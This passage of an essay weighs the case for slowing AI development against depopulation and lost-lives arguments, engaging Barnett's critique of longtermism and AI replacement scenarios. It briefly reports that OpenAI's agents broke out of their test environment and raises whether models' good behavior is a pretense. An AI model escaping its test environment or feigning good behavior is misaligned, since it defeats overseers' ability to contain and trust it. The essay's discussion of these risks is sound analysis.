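In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high." In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that there can be an upper limit if running experiments faster makes them disproportionately riskier. An aging economy that grows by 1 percent a year could be below the safest rate while frontier AI, which now helps build its own successors, is above it. The best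 policy would then be to speed up most technology and slow frontier AI.

### A very small population

Spears and Geruso have a different concern about depopulation. As Kuruc summarizes it, a very small humanity could be easier to wipe out and would produce little of value. They write in *After the Spike* that "no future is more likely" than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves (quoted in Morris). Chappell calls low fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around."

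Population decline is slow. At a fertility rate of 1.66, a population whose age structure has settled shrinks by about 0.7 percent a year. Starting from 10 billion, it would fall to 1 billion in roughly 330 years and to 1 million in roughly 1,300. At a worldwide rate of 0.75, close to South Korea's, it would reach 1 million in about 275 years. A local famine or epidemic could threaten a population that small, especially if everyone lived in one region.

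A slowdown of a few years would not bring humanity close to that point. After twenty years of decline at 0.7 percent a year, a population of 10 billion would still be 8.7 billion, more than are alive today. A ban lasting several centuries would be different, but governments would have a long time to notice the decline and lift the ban.

AI is also an uncertain remedy for depopulation. It could do the work of the researchers and carers that a shrinking population lacks without leading anyone to have more children. Yango's model predicts slightly more births as AI raises incomes, but fertility has mostly fallen as countries got richer. Anyone who treats depopulation as a reason to hurry AI development has to explain how AI would raise the birth rate or keep a tiny population safe.

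### Barnett's criticism

Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, rejects the astronomical-waste argument itself. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says the argument works for an asteroid that destroys all intelligent life, but not for AI systems that kill everyone, because those systems would survive and could settle the stars themselves. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement," which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but would not leave the universe empty.

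He concludes that we should weigh those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At today's death rate, the number would be about 620 million. Reducing the risk by one point would save an expected 82 million lives, or one percent of the world's population. The ten-year delay would therefore save more lives than it would lose if AI medicine could have prevented fewer than about one in eight of those deaths.

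A common reply is that the AI systems might not be conscious, in which case they could build a magnificent civilization that nobody experiences, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children." Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological brains can produce moral value. But even if the chance that AI lives would be worthless is only 10 percent, and they would otherwise be as good as human lives, the expected loss from replacement is a tenth of an astronomical future. That raises Bostrom's threshold for a two-year slowdown from 2 in a billion to 2 in 100 million, which is still tiny.

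Barnett could answer that an AI civilization is as likely to be better than a human one as worse, so the two possibilities cancel out. That is hard to rule out, though systems that had killed everyone would be unlikely to build a kind world. Charlie Guthmann, a commenter on Barnett's essay, fears such systems might fill the universe with suffering, and says he cares about this even though he would be dead.

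Barnett also objects that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so he gives little weight to claims about the next billion years. He adds that a delay would matter in the long run only if it put the world on a permanently better course, and that it might just postpone an AI takeover. Guthmann replies that some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Someone who knew five million years ago that humans were coming could have guessed that they would dominate chimpanzees, without foreseeing anything else about them.

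Extinction is also one of the few events whose effects are sure to last, but it is uncertain whether a slowdown would prevent it. Barnett expects little benefit, because aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer through widespread use rather than pauses. But engineers could study a plane crash and improve the design, while nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Barnett also wrote in January that he saw no evidence that the good behavior of current models was a pretense. He may still be right, but six months later OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so good behavior in ordinary conversations is not enough to show that a model is safe.

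If Barnett is right about prediction, the long-run demographic arguments fail too. They assume that birth rates will stay low for centuries, but demographers don't even agree on when the world's population will peak. It would be inconsistent to set aside the far future when it favors caution and then cite it as a reason to fear depopulation.

### Whether fewer births are a loss

On the total view, it is a loss when someone who would have had a good life is never born. On the person-affecting view it isn't, because that person never exists to be worse off, so falling births matter only for their effects on other people, such as old people left without carers. Bostrom adds that almost any large policy changes when couples conceive, and therefore which people are born, so on this view a policy's effects on distant generations give no general reason for or against it.

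The difference matters a great deal for Jones's Empty Planet scenario. If Kuruc is right that a smaller population leaves income per life unchanged, the only loss from a shrinking population is the people who would have been born later. Someone who holds the person-affecting view has little reason to regret that they never exist.

On either view, someone who gives missing births heavy weight must also give extinction heavy weight. If it is bad that only 30 billion more people will be born at a fertility rate of 1.66, it is worse if an AI catastrophe means that no one else is born. The total view therefore makes depopulation a more serious problem, but it also makes a risky launch harder to justify.

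Concern for the long-run future could still favor speed if AI ended the population decline. Suppose the population falls by 0.7 percent a year until AI arrives, then stays the same size forever. A two-year delay would make every later generation 1.4 percent smaller. To offset this, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.4 percentage points, more than ten times the reduction needed to offset the economic loss on a person-affecting view. A twenty-year ban would have to reduce the risk by about 13 points.

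The effect is this large only if the population never grows back. If fertility rose to 2.2 after AI arrived, the population would recover from the two-year delay in about six years and from the twenty-year ban in about sixty. The lives lost in between would be few compared with all the lives in a future of even ten thousand years. World fertility is also close to the replacement rate today, so a slowdown in the next few years would come before most of the decline that AI might prevent.
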